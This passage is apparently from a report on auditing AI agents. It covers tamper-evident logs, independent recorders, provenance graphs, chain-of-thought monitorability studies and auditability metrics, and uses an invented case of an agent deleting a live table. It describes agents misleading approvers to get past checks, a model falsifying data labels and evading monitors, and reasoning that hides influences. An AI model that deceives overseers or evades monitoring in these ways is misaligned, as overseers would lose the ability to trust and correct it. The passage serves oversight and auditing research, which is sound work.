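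Anchoring can be cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, against $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices. At one event a second, up to 100 seconds of the latest records would be unanchored. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds and raise the low-fee network's cost to about $23.

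They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits, and they reserve the blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral intermediary. Dana's company could probably get most of the benefit by emailing a hash to its outside auditor every few minutes.

An anchored hash proves only that the log existed in a certain form by a certain time. An operator can delay anchoring and change the records first, so someone has to check that the hashes arrive on schedule. A reviewer can't use the hash to restore a record that the company has lost. If an event never reached the recorder, a reviewer can't tell from the hash that it is missing, because the recorder computed the batch's root without it.

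### A recorder outside the agent's reach

The usual reply to these gaps is that the agent shouldn't write its own log. Sharif's draft lets an agent record itself at the lowest levels of trust but recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway, at the higher ones. That recorder should sign with its own key. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, argues that an agent can't forge its audit trail if the signing key belongs to whoever operates the log.

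That answer works well when the agent is under suspicion. In the deleted-table case, the gateway handled both attempts and the database confirmed the result, so the model couldn't have hidden the attempts or the result by omitting them from its closing message.

Sharif goes further, claiming that an independent recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That isn't true if Dana's company runs both the agent and the gateway, because the company has the same incentive whichever component writes the records. Separating the recorder from the agent protects against the agent, but guarding against the company requires an outside operator or at least an outside copy of the hashes.

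A separate recorder can also miss actions that bypass it. An agent might find a stored password and connect directly to the database, leaving the gateway with nothing to record. Bindschaedler and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of audit by software. They suggest running the gateway inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that can prove to an outsider which program it is running. A reviewer could then confirm that the company hadn't altered the gateway. They leave this to future work and accept that a stolen hardware key or a route outside the protected area would remain risks.

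A simpler check is to compare the recorder's log with one from the other end of the connection. If the database lists twelve commands from the agent's account and the gateway lists eleven, the reviewer knows that the gateway's log is missing one.

The timing of an entry also matters. If the gateway writes its entry after the command has run, a reviewer can't tell whether it checked the rule beforehand. Sharif's August 2026 revision therefore requires software to record a denied or escalated decision before anything executes. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, software must write an authorisation record before every action that changes something outside the agent, and is expected to write an outcome record afterwards. A reviewer who finds an authorisation record without an outcome record has reason to look for a missing event. But the recorder itself fills in the field stating whether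 an entry came before the action. To check that claim, a reviewer would want an outside timestamp, which the draft makes optional.

The draft also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit records and uses hashes instead. Dana's reviewer would find a hash of the deletion command. They could hash `DROP TABLE customers_v2` in the draft's exact format and check whether the two hashes matched. To check the runbook, they would need the old page itself, which the company may keep in a separate store under the same record identifier.

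### Provenance graphs

Each link in a hash chain shows only that one record came after another. If an agent makes two tool calls at once, the recorder still has to put one first. Bindschaedler and colleagues tag such calls as concurrent so a reviewer doesn't mistake the order of recording for cause and effect.

A provenance graph records dependence explicitly. The standard vocabulary is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It has three kinds of node: entities, such as a document or a command; activities, such as a model call; and agents, a term that in PROV covers any person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. Named relations connect the nodes. Part of a graph for the deleted table might look like this:

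- The model call `used` the runbook and the table listing.
- The deletion request `wasGeneratedBy` the model call.
- The text on Lee's screen `wasDerivedFrom` that request.
- Lee's approval `used` the text on the screen.
- The deletion `used` the approved command and `wasAssociatedWith` the operations agent, which `actedOnBehalfOf` Dana.

In the graph, the only path from the table listing to Lee's approval runs through the agent's description of the table. Lee would have known about the recent write only if the agent had mentioned it, and the agent hadn't. In a time-ordered list, the listing comes several minutes before the approval, so a reader might assume that Lee could have seen the write.

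A path in the graph still doesn't show that a decision was justified. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues separate what influenced an action from what supports it, because a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. They therefore propose two views of a run, one showing how it unfolded and one showing which evidence supports which claim. Two runs that unfolded differently can have the same support view, so neither view can replace the other.

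Graphs become harder to build when agents delegate work across companies, because each company holds only part of the record. An IETF draft on auditing delegation proposes that agents pass audit information with the task, so reviewers can link the user's intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the execution. Agent Flight Recorder makes a similar link by storing the hash of the requesting agent's event in the receiving agent's log. If the requesting company later edited its event, the hash in the receiving company's log would no longer match.

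### Measured results and design claims

These techniques are old, but few agent systems use them. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed, and Wang and colleagues also found that such records were rarely reported.

The current designs also protect different records. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian proposed audit trails in 2026 that Nian and colleagues describe as hash-chained, append-only records naming the person or system behind each event. The trails record events in a model's life, such as the start of fine-tuning or the completion of a deployment. They would help a reviewer establish who released the model that Dana's agent ran on, but they don't cover the agent's tool calls, retries or approvals.

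Agent Flight Recorder covers tool calls and approvals, and its authors measured more than its resistance to tampering. They planted failures in invented logs and searched for them. A text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search on the structured fields returned only the relevant one. This large practical gain came from the fields, not the hashes. The authors wrote the queries and compared their system with plain JSON logs, so the gain would probably be smaller against a mature audit product.

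*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes a broader, less tested design. One component checks a proposed action against the whole chain of delegation, and four others enforce the decision at the network, identity, device and data levels. A single evidence record binds the decision to what each of the four did. The paper reports that evidence for reviewers could be reconstructed in every trial and that the tamper checks worked as designed, but the trials covered only the core of the policy engine. The paper argues for its wider guarantees, including that the evidence is sufficient, but does not formally prove them, and it leaves testing the full system to later work.

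Sharif's draft describes a format for others to implement. The IETF's page for the March 2026 version lists it as an individual submission with no publication stream, so it isn't an IETF standard. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it.

Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a tool from their own group, as evidence that signed records are practical while an agent is running. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it executes, scans the arguments, checks them against policy, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It writes signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a call. The added delay was at least 14.7 milliseconds for the slowest 5% and at least 23.1 for the slowest 1%. These times include extracting the arguments, a network round trip, classification and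 the policy check. Nian and colleagues don't specify the hardware or give a separate figure for signing and storing the record.

In other tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that its developers had selected, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It supports 14 agent frameworks. The results show that checking and recording every call can be fast enough to use, since a model call typically takes one to thirty seconds, but they leave open how well the records would stand up in a dispute. Aegis also records the immediate caller more reliably than the chain of people and agents behind it. Nian and colleagues ask for independent replication.

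Laboratory figures for recording overhead vary widely, partly because the tests measure different things. Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for plain JSON. *AuditWeave* (2026), a recording library, reports that hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding an item to a list in memory but still handled about 44,600 events a second.

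Storage affects the time needed to write an audit record more than hashing does. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), writing a record took about 0.05 milliseconds in memory but between 6 and 9 milliseconds in a product that wrote to a database. The database figures come from only 31 writes, but a company should still expect write times closer to those than to the microseconds in a prototype. Even that delay is a weak reason to leave records unprotected.

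The security claims are less tested. *Proof of Execution* (2026) measured about 2.7 milliseconds of overhead for its signed execution records, but its prototype test excluded attackers who forge a signature or break the hash links. The paper relies on a theorem for those cases.

Completeness is the least tested claim, although an omission may be the easiest way to mislead a reviewer. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a proxy that enforces signed permissions and aims to record 100% of calls "by construction", but so far that figure is only a target. The paper has a sensible plan to test it, which is to restart the proxy and interrupt its decision service while the agent is working, then compare the calls that reached the outside service with the records in the log and count any gap as a defect.

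## The case for seeing the agent's reasoning

Even with a complete evidence chain, Dana's managers would still have to work out what kind of failure they had. An agent that trusted the outdated runbook would have tried the deletion and then asked Lee to approve the removal of an "old test table". So would an agent that obeyed an instruction someone had planted in the runbook, or one that knew the table was live and picked a description that would get past Lee. The reasoning trace may be the only record that separates these explanations, as these invented lines show:

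| Explanation | What the agent might have written before asking Lee | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | "The runbook lists this as a load-test copy, so I'll describe it as test data." | Correct the runbook |
| Planted instruction | "The runbook tells me to remove this table and call it a test table." | Find out who edited the runbook |
| Deliberate rule-breaking | "The listing shows a recent write, so this is live. Lee would refuse, so I'll call it test data." | Withdraw the agent and check its other runs |

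The evidence chain lets a reviewer check the stored runbook for the planted instruction, but it doesn't help the reviewer tell error from deliberate rule-breaking, because the agent read the same documents and took the same steps in both cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its newest flagship model, similarly argues that someone who sees only what an agent does can catch a highly destructive action, but that subtle misbehaviour can look just like an honest mistake. If a model does badly on a safety test, for example, its answers alone won't show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose.

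In *The Reasoning Revolution*, Seifried (2025) describes a colleague asking him why he had created an entry in a shared Airtable database two months earlier. He had no memory of it. Airtable's audit log showed that the entry came from an access token he had set up for AI tools, so he knew where to look. In his saved conversation with Claude, he found his own request and the model's reasons for choosing a different database from the one he had named. The analysis took him 15 minutes. He took Claude's stated reasons at face value, which was reasonable for a harmless entry in the wrong place but would be risky if the entry had been a payment.

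### Why a model might write down its real reasons

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, makes the best-known argument for relying on these traces. It starts from the training of reasoning models, which generate a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers mostly reward the final answer rather than the reasoning text. Training therefore puts less pressure on the reasoning to look good than on the answer, so the reasoning may include intentions that would not be visible in the answer. In tests, misbehaving models have written lines such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which a reviewer would want to see in the planted-instruction case.

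Korbak and colleagues also argue that on hard tasks a model has to write its reasoning down. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which compute each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from a late layer can't go back to an earlier one during that pass. To run those results through the earlier layers, the model has to write a token and then read it back. The written text serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through it. People can usually understand the text because the model learned to write from human language.

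On easier tasks, a model may reason in writing out of habit, which Korbak and colleagues call a propensity. They consider this a less robust basis for monitoring because training or the model's awareness of being watched could change the habit.

This argument is weaker for most of Dana's case. An agent would probably need written reasoning for a long plan to copy data out of a company undetected, but probably not to choose a table from a list of 41 and describe it in five words. Many damaging agent mistakes are this simple, so a reviewer often depends on the model writing out its reasoning even when the task doesn't require it.

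### Whether the text exists and who can read it

A reviewer has to establish whether a trace existed before asking whether it is honest. A blank field could mean that the software failed to save the reasoning, that the provider withheld it, or that the model generated none. The last explanation is plausible because OpenAI reports that Astra produces empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the span for the model call lists 600 reasoning tokens but the field is blank, the model did generate reasoning, and someone may still have the text.

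The next check is whether the reviewer has the raw text or a summary. A summary of the trace from Dana's run might read "Checked the runbook, requested approval and removed an old test table". That is accurate, but it leaves out the most important sentence, in which the agent decides to describe the table to Lee as test data.

Access varies with the provider and with who is asking:

- **OpenAI** lets Codex users read only a summary, but its own automated monitor reads Astra's chains of thought along with the tool calls and results. The company has extended this monitoring to customers' tool-using runs.
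- **Outside testers** get what the developer allows. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. It had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare some results with the older GPT-5.5.
- **Anthropic's** Claude left readable thinking text in Seifried's saved conversation in 2025, though his post doesn't specify whether this was the raw text or a summary.
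- **Open-weight models**, which anyone can download and run, give a company the most control. If Dana's company hosted one, it could save the raw reasoning itself.

A customer can't learn from any of this how long a provider keeps raw reasoning from ordinary use. A company that expects to need that reasoning should set the retention period in the contract, because it may be too late to ask after an incident.

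Showing everyone the raw text could also make it less informative. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers make it visible to users, because developers might then feel pressure to train the reasoning to look safe.

The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for its reasoning trace. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and searched their output for words that showed a model had noticed a misleading hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword matching is crude, but a gap this wide is unlikely to come from the method alone.

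### What a planted hint reveals

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They can't judge this from the text alone, so they usually test it by changing the input and observing what happens to the answer.

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. The model now answers B, and its reasoning argues for B on scientific grounds without mentioning the professor. Since the researcher changed nothing else, the hint probably changed the answer, and the reasoning omits its influence.

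Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, they added misleading features such as an expert's suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the correct option. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. Those models reasoned only when prompted to. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mention such cues significantly more often.

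*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), the best-known test of reasoning models, inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. The models still usually failed to acknowledge the hints that had influenced their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

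Young's own test used the same six categories on 498 questions. He ran each question once without a hint and once with each type, and counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer it suggested. This happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The models disclosed it in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did no better in any consistent way, but the kind of hint made a large difference:

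| What the model was told | Disclosed in its reasoning |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models' reasoning disclosed cheating more often than it disclosed deference to an expert or to their own past answers. If agents behave the same way, a reviewer should trust a trace less when the agent had read its own old notes or a manager's opinion.

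The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double the earlier 39%. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge was more lenient. A second scoring method, which checked for keywords before using three other models, raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9% on the same responses. Hosted models' answers also vary even when the prompt is the same, so with only one run of each version, some of the switches may have been due to chance.

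Chen and colleagues' 25% covers only cases where a planted hint changed the answer, so it does not mean that three-quarters of Claude's reasoning was false. A trace can omit the hint and still contain accurate reasoning about the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the test demands too much, because it assumes a model's computation can be written out in full as a step-by-step account. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that a trace may omit the hint because its length is limited, which makes it incomplete but not unfaithful.

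That objection is a persuasive defence of the models, but it doesn't help a reviewer much. Whether the agent hid the recent write to `customers_v2` or ran out of room to mention it, the reviewer can't treat the write's absence from the trace as proof that it played no part.

Researchers running hint tests also have an advantage over incident reviewers because, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out, they plant one known cue and measure one behaviour chosen in advance. An agent in a real incident may have read forty documents, any of which could have mattered. The paper also cites unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue, in which a model may answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and again when asked whether Y is greater than X, with an argument for each answer.

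Dana's reviewer could use this method by rerunning the cleanup task many times, half with the original table listing and half with a copy that shows no write for a year. If the agent drops the table equally often in both halves, the recent write probably had little effect on its choice. If it drops the table less often when the listing shows the recent write, the write influences the model, even if no trace mentions it. As with any rerun, this would show how often the agent drops the table, but the original run might have been an exception.

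### Whether hard tasks force the reasoning into the open

Hint tests mostly use questions that a model can answer without writing out much reasoning. People who defend the traces reply that written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which sufficiently difficult tasks forced models to reveal their reasoning.

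In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested part of this reply. They took correct answers from Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, changed one step in the reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the final answer was wrong, the model had probably relied on the altered text. Wrong answers followed in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. On the school mathematics, the model usually reached the right answer despite the altered step, so its answers depended little on the written reasoning.

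The three sets didn't all use the same kinds of alteration, so Jia and Mu also compared the sets using only changes to numbers. The error rate was 16 times higher on multistep arithmetic from the harder set than on school mathematics. This is good evidence that difficulty matters, at least in models this small. A model trained to reason carried fewer of the errors through, and difficulty had less effect on it.

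Even a strong result of this kind would support only half of what a reviewer needs. Jia and Mu tested whether the text shapes the answer, which they distinguish from whether the text describes the model's internal computation. An agent could depend on every step it wrote down and still leave out the deciding consideration.

There is also evidence against the reply. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work describing some reasoning as "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Models also need written reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning, the model could still do far more than its predecessors. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks a model can manage without reasoning may have become about ten times longer. OpenAI does not currently plan to offer the no-reasoning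 setting to customers.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

A trace can be useful without being a faithful explanation. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines monitorability as whether someone reading the trace can detect a particular behaviour. If Dana's agent had written "the listing shows a recent write" and then given a false reason for the deletion, the trace would be unfaithful, but a reviewer would still learn that the agent had noticed the write.

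OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, and other tests suggested that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

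OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors, but the system card also reports a decline when nobody had asked the model to hide anything. In those tests, Astra performed a task and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. For most lengths of chain of thought, the second model did worse with Astra's than with Sol's.

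Most of the gap came from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence, and it narrowed when Astra wrote more. The gap persisted in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions where the patient had offered an opinion. In both, a change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the change. Dana's reviewer faces a similar situation, where the trace gives a sensible reason but the real influence may be something else.

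Without the reasoning, however, the second model could interpret Astra's actions more easily than Sol's. Some of that improvement was real, because Astra's final answers cited the hint more often, but OpenAI attributes other parts to flaws in the tests. When given both the reasoning and the actions, the second model still generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

The cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning text is uncertain. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) covers experts' concern that Astra uses a looped design, in which the model passes information through the same layers several times before writing each token. This would let it do more computation between tokens, which weakens the working-memory argument. Several of the experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.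 OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design doesn't explain Astra's greater control. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) found in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* that small looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although more loops did reduce monitorability on some tasks. Their models were far smaller than Astra, so the question remains open for the largest systems.

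### Reading a trace as testimony

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model, and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using the technique did so. A reviewer can accept that warning and still read the trace as evidence of what the agent wrote before acting, but has to check the trace's claims against the record of actions.

Some of those claims are easy to check. If the agent wrote that the runbook described `customers_v2` as a load-test copy, the reviewer can compare that with the stored page. If it wrote that it had verified the table was unused, there should be a matching tool call, and its absence would be a reason to doubt the rest of the account.

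An admission usually deserves more weight than an innocent explanation. If the agent had written that the table was live and that it would mislead Lee, this would be strong evidence of deliberate rule-breaking, because the task gave it little reason to invent such a line. An innocent trace is much weaker evidence because, as Korbak and colleagues caution, a model can do the harmful part of its reasoning internally and leave benign-looking text when a task doesn't require written reasoning.

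Admissions in an agent's reasoning also need to be checked against its final work. In OpenAI's tests, some of Sol's reasoning on coding tasks looked suspicious because it included shortcuts that Sol later reversed. A reviewer who quoted the reasoning and ignored the final code would have wrongly accused the model.

Text the agent wrote before acting is also better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When testers asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Dana could ask her agent why it dropped the table, but its answer would be new text, generated after the outcome was known.

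The reviewer could fairly report from the original trace that the agent gave the runbook as its reason for the deletion. But the reviewer couldn't call the deletion an honest mistake, because the trace contains no mention of the recent write.

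## Why a large log can leave the main questions undecidable

A larger archive sometimes answers more questions, as people who favour logging everything expect. The table listing that showed the recent write is one example. But more records in the same format can't show whether the deletion complied with rule DB-7 if that format omits a fact the rule depends on. DB-7 requires a named approver for dropping a production table. Suppose Dana's company copies events from all its systems into one central log with a fixed schema, meaning a set list of fields for each record. The schema has no field for an approver, and the approval system has since deleted its own log. A reviewer can see that the command was approved but not who approved it.

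*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, proposes measuring this problem by breaking a reviewer's conclusion into parts and scoring a log on how well it supports each part.

### The five parts of a verdict

The conclusion that a reviewer has to defend is, in their notation,

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under review, c is the context in which it happened, ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated rule, r is whoever or whatever was responsible, and σ is the protection on the supporting records. Each part depends on a separate condition:

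| Part of the verdict | In the deleted-table case | Condition the log must meet |
|---|---|---|
| s: action | `DROP TABLE customers_v2`, in production | Action recoverability: the log preserves what the agent did |
| c: context | A second attempt, after a denial and an approval | Lifecycle coverage: the log includes retries, approvals and handoffs |
| ν: compliance | Complied with DB-7 | Policy checkability: the log has what the rule depends on |
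| r: responsibility | The database tool, acting for the agent, acting for Dana | Responsibility attribution: the log connects the action to the person who started it |
| σ: integrity | Hash-chained records | Evidence integrity: later changes are detectable |

A log can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions, but not that a policy check blocked the first draft, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the new version. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether the email was routine or a successful attempt to get round the check.

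They give an informal argument that a verdict needs all five conditions and no others. For example, they count timeliness as part of policy checkability, and they treat privacy as a limit on how a company collects evidence rather than as a separate condition. They concede that agents with physical effects might need a further condition.

### Scoring the deleted-table run

The first four conditions have two metrics each. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that Dana's agent went on to clear other tables, and that the whole run had 40 policy-relevant actions. The central log recorded 38 of them. The other two were commands that the gateway denied, including the first attempt on `customers_v2`.

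The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, so it is 38/40, or 0.95. To measure record fidelity, the reviewer lists the fields needed to reconstruct each recorded action's outside effect, works out what fraction of them the log has, and averages those fractions across all recorded actions. If each of the 38 actions needs five fields and the log has 152 of the 190, record fidelity is 0.80. A company needs both scores because a log that recorded only the name of the tool for every action would have perfect coverage and almost no fidelity.

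Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of phases, such as a denial or an approval, that a reviewer can identify from the log. If the run had 20 phases and the log omitted the two denied attempts, the score would be 18/20, or 0.90. The score would be the same if those two phases had contained a thousand steps instead of two. The companion metric, gap burden, therefore counts the steps in the missing phases. A company can count seconds instead, as long as it always uses the same unit.

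For policy checkability, Nian and colleagues consider only structural policies, which are rules that software can check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The decidability rate is the share of these rules for which the log supports a definite answer, either "comply" or "violate". Suppose ten rules apply to the run, and four depend on who approved a command, which the schema has no field for. The decidability rate is then 0.60. A second metric measures the delay between a violation and when the log contains enough information to establish it. If the central log received its records overnight, a violation at 09:16 would go undetected until the next day.

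Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions that a reviewer can trace back to the person who started them. Suppose each action has a chain of three links, from the database tool to the agent to Dana. The log supports the full chain for ten actions, only the first two links for 28, and nothing for the two missing actions. Completeness is then 10/40, or 0.25, and the average recovered depth is (10 × 3 + 28 × 2 + 2 × 0)/40, or 2.15 links. In 28 of the 40 chains, the only missing link is Dana, whom the reviewer most wants to identify.

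A run counts as auditable only if its record reaches a minimum on each of the main scores, including integrity, and its gap burden is no higher than a set maximum. A company therefore can't make up for a score of 0.60 on decidable rules by scoring 0.95 on coverage. However, Nian and colleagues offer no evidence on where to set these limits, which probably depend on how much damage an agent can do.

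### Why one missing field can defeat a rule

The central result in the paper, Proposition 1, concerns the decidability rate. Let π be a rule, L the log, and F(π) the set of fields that the rule depends on. Let S(π) be the steps whose records could help decide the rule, including any approval steps, and let F̂(s; L) be the fields about step s that a reviewer can recover from anywhere in the log. Then, provided that S(π) contains at least one step:

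If some field f in F(π) is missing from F̂(s; L) for every step s in S(π), then π(L) = ⊥.

The symbol ⊥ means "undecidable from the record". If a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, a reviewer can't tell from the log whether the agent complied.

The proof takes a few lines. To decide the rule, a reviewer needs every required field from at least one relevant step, which means that

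F(π) ⊆ ⋃ F̂(s; L), taken over all s in S(π).

The field f is in the set on the left but in none of the sets that make up the union on the right. The condition therefore fails, and the rule is undecidable.

Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", since it follows mostly from their definition of a decidable rule. It is useful in practice because the condition doesn't include the number of events. The table compares two ways for Dana's company to improve its log. It could run a cleanup ten times as long and log it in the same way, or it could add an approver field and make sure the approval system fills it in.

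| | Original log | Ten times as many events | Approver field added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant actions recorded | 38 of 40 (0.95) | 380 of 400 (0.95) | 38 of 40 (0.95) |
| Fields needed to reconstruct effects | 152 of 190 (0.80) | 1,520 of 1,900 (0.80) | 152 of 190 (0.80) |
| Rules decidable | 6 of 10 (0.60) | 6 of 10 (0.60) | 10 of 10 (1.00) |

The last column assumes that the four rules lacked nothing else. Record fidelity stays at 0.80 because a reviewer doesn't need the approver's name to reconstruct what a command did to the database. For the same reason, the company could raise both coverage and fidelity to 1.00 and still have four undecidable rules.

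*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) suggests a more intuitive explanation. Different behaviour can produce the same log, so an auditor has to consider everything that could have led to it. For example, Lee might approve the deletion, which complies with DB-7, or a script might approve it automatically, which violates DB-7. Both put the same approval record into the central log because the schema lacks the field that would distinguish them. Extra records help only if they would differ between the two cases.

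Supporters of logging everything can fairly reply that the union in the proof covers every record in the archive, including emails and chat messages. If Lee had written "approved the `customers_v2` drop" to a colleague and the company had kept the message, the reviewer could recover the missing name. Proposition 1 therefore gives no reason to prefer a small archive, and a company that keeps many kinds of record has a better chance of deciding a rule than one that keeps many records of the same kind. But recovering a missing fact this way depends on luck. When OpenAI lost part of its audit log, nothing else it had kept identified who made the changes.

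The proposition also treats the required fields as a fixed list, but the list can depend on the facts. DB-7 covers only production tables, so if the log showed that a table was in a test database, the reviewer could clear the deletion without knowing who approved it. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) describes a suitable algorithm, which checks as much of a policy as an incomplete log allows and outputs the rest as a "residual policy". For the deleted table, the residual policy might be "a named person approved this command". The reviewer then knows what to look for in other systems, which is more useful than a bare "undecidable".

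### When silence has two meanings

Because the first denial is missing, the central log shows one attempt to drop `customers_v2`, then an approval and the deletion. The log would look the same if the gateway had held the first attempt until someone approved it. A reviewer who assumed the log was complete would conclude that the agent had gone through the approval process from the start, and would miss the refusal.

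Lifecycle phase coverage doesn't solve this problem, because calculating it requires knowing how many phases took place, which is what the reviewer is trying to find out. Action coverage has the same limitation, because a reviewer with 38 records has no reason to suspect there should be 40 unless another source, such as the gateway's own log, lists the other two. These scores are therefore most useful in tests, where engineers know exactly what the agent did. The decidability rate is easier to use in advance. Dana's company could have listed the fields each of its ten rules depends on, compared the list with the schema, and found the missing approver field before running the agent.

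Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase as a possible remedy for missing phases. The gateway would write one record when it begins a policy check and another, with the result, when it finishes. If a start marker had no matching end marker, the reviewer would know that a check took place and that its result is missing.

This is only a partial remedy, and they still regard the problem as open. If the gateway loses its connection to the central log, both markers are lost and their absence is as ambiguous as before. It would help if the harness wrote the start marker, "sent to the gateway", and the gateway recorded what it decided. The company could also require a result for every check, including "no approval needed", so that a blank always indicates a fault. None of these changes would reveal a command that reached the database without passing through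 the harness or the gateway.

### How common the gaps are

Nian and colleagues claim that most agent systems aren't ready for an audit. They support this with a scan of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

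These numbers measure security weaknesses, not auditability. The scanner described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) looks for problems such as exposed passwords, excessive permissions and tools that pass a model's text straight to a command line, but it doesn't count missing log fields. Nian and colleagues use it as a proxy for auditability because, they argue, a system with unchecked tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions. That goes too far. A tool that runs any command the model sends can still log every command exactly, and a very secure agent may keep no log at all. The scan is reasonable evidence that developers of these projects neglected basic precautions. They may well have neglected logging too, but someone would have to look at the logs to find out.

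Some of the 617 findings may also be false positives, since only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the same group used a later version to scan OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. The scanner did much better on its developers' own benchmark, where it found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities and raised six false alarms. But it reads code without running the agent, so it can't establish whether an attacker could reach a weakness. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, counted only vulnerabilities they could trigger in LangFlow, an open-source agent application. Agent Audit found none, a rival tool found three, and their own tool found 11.

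*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It examines 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, it assesses whether a reader could find out how the agent's actions were controlled and reviewed.

| What the documents explained | Clearly | Partly |
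|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 |
| The limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check of the agent's work | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for someone to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

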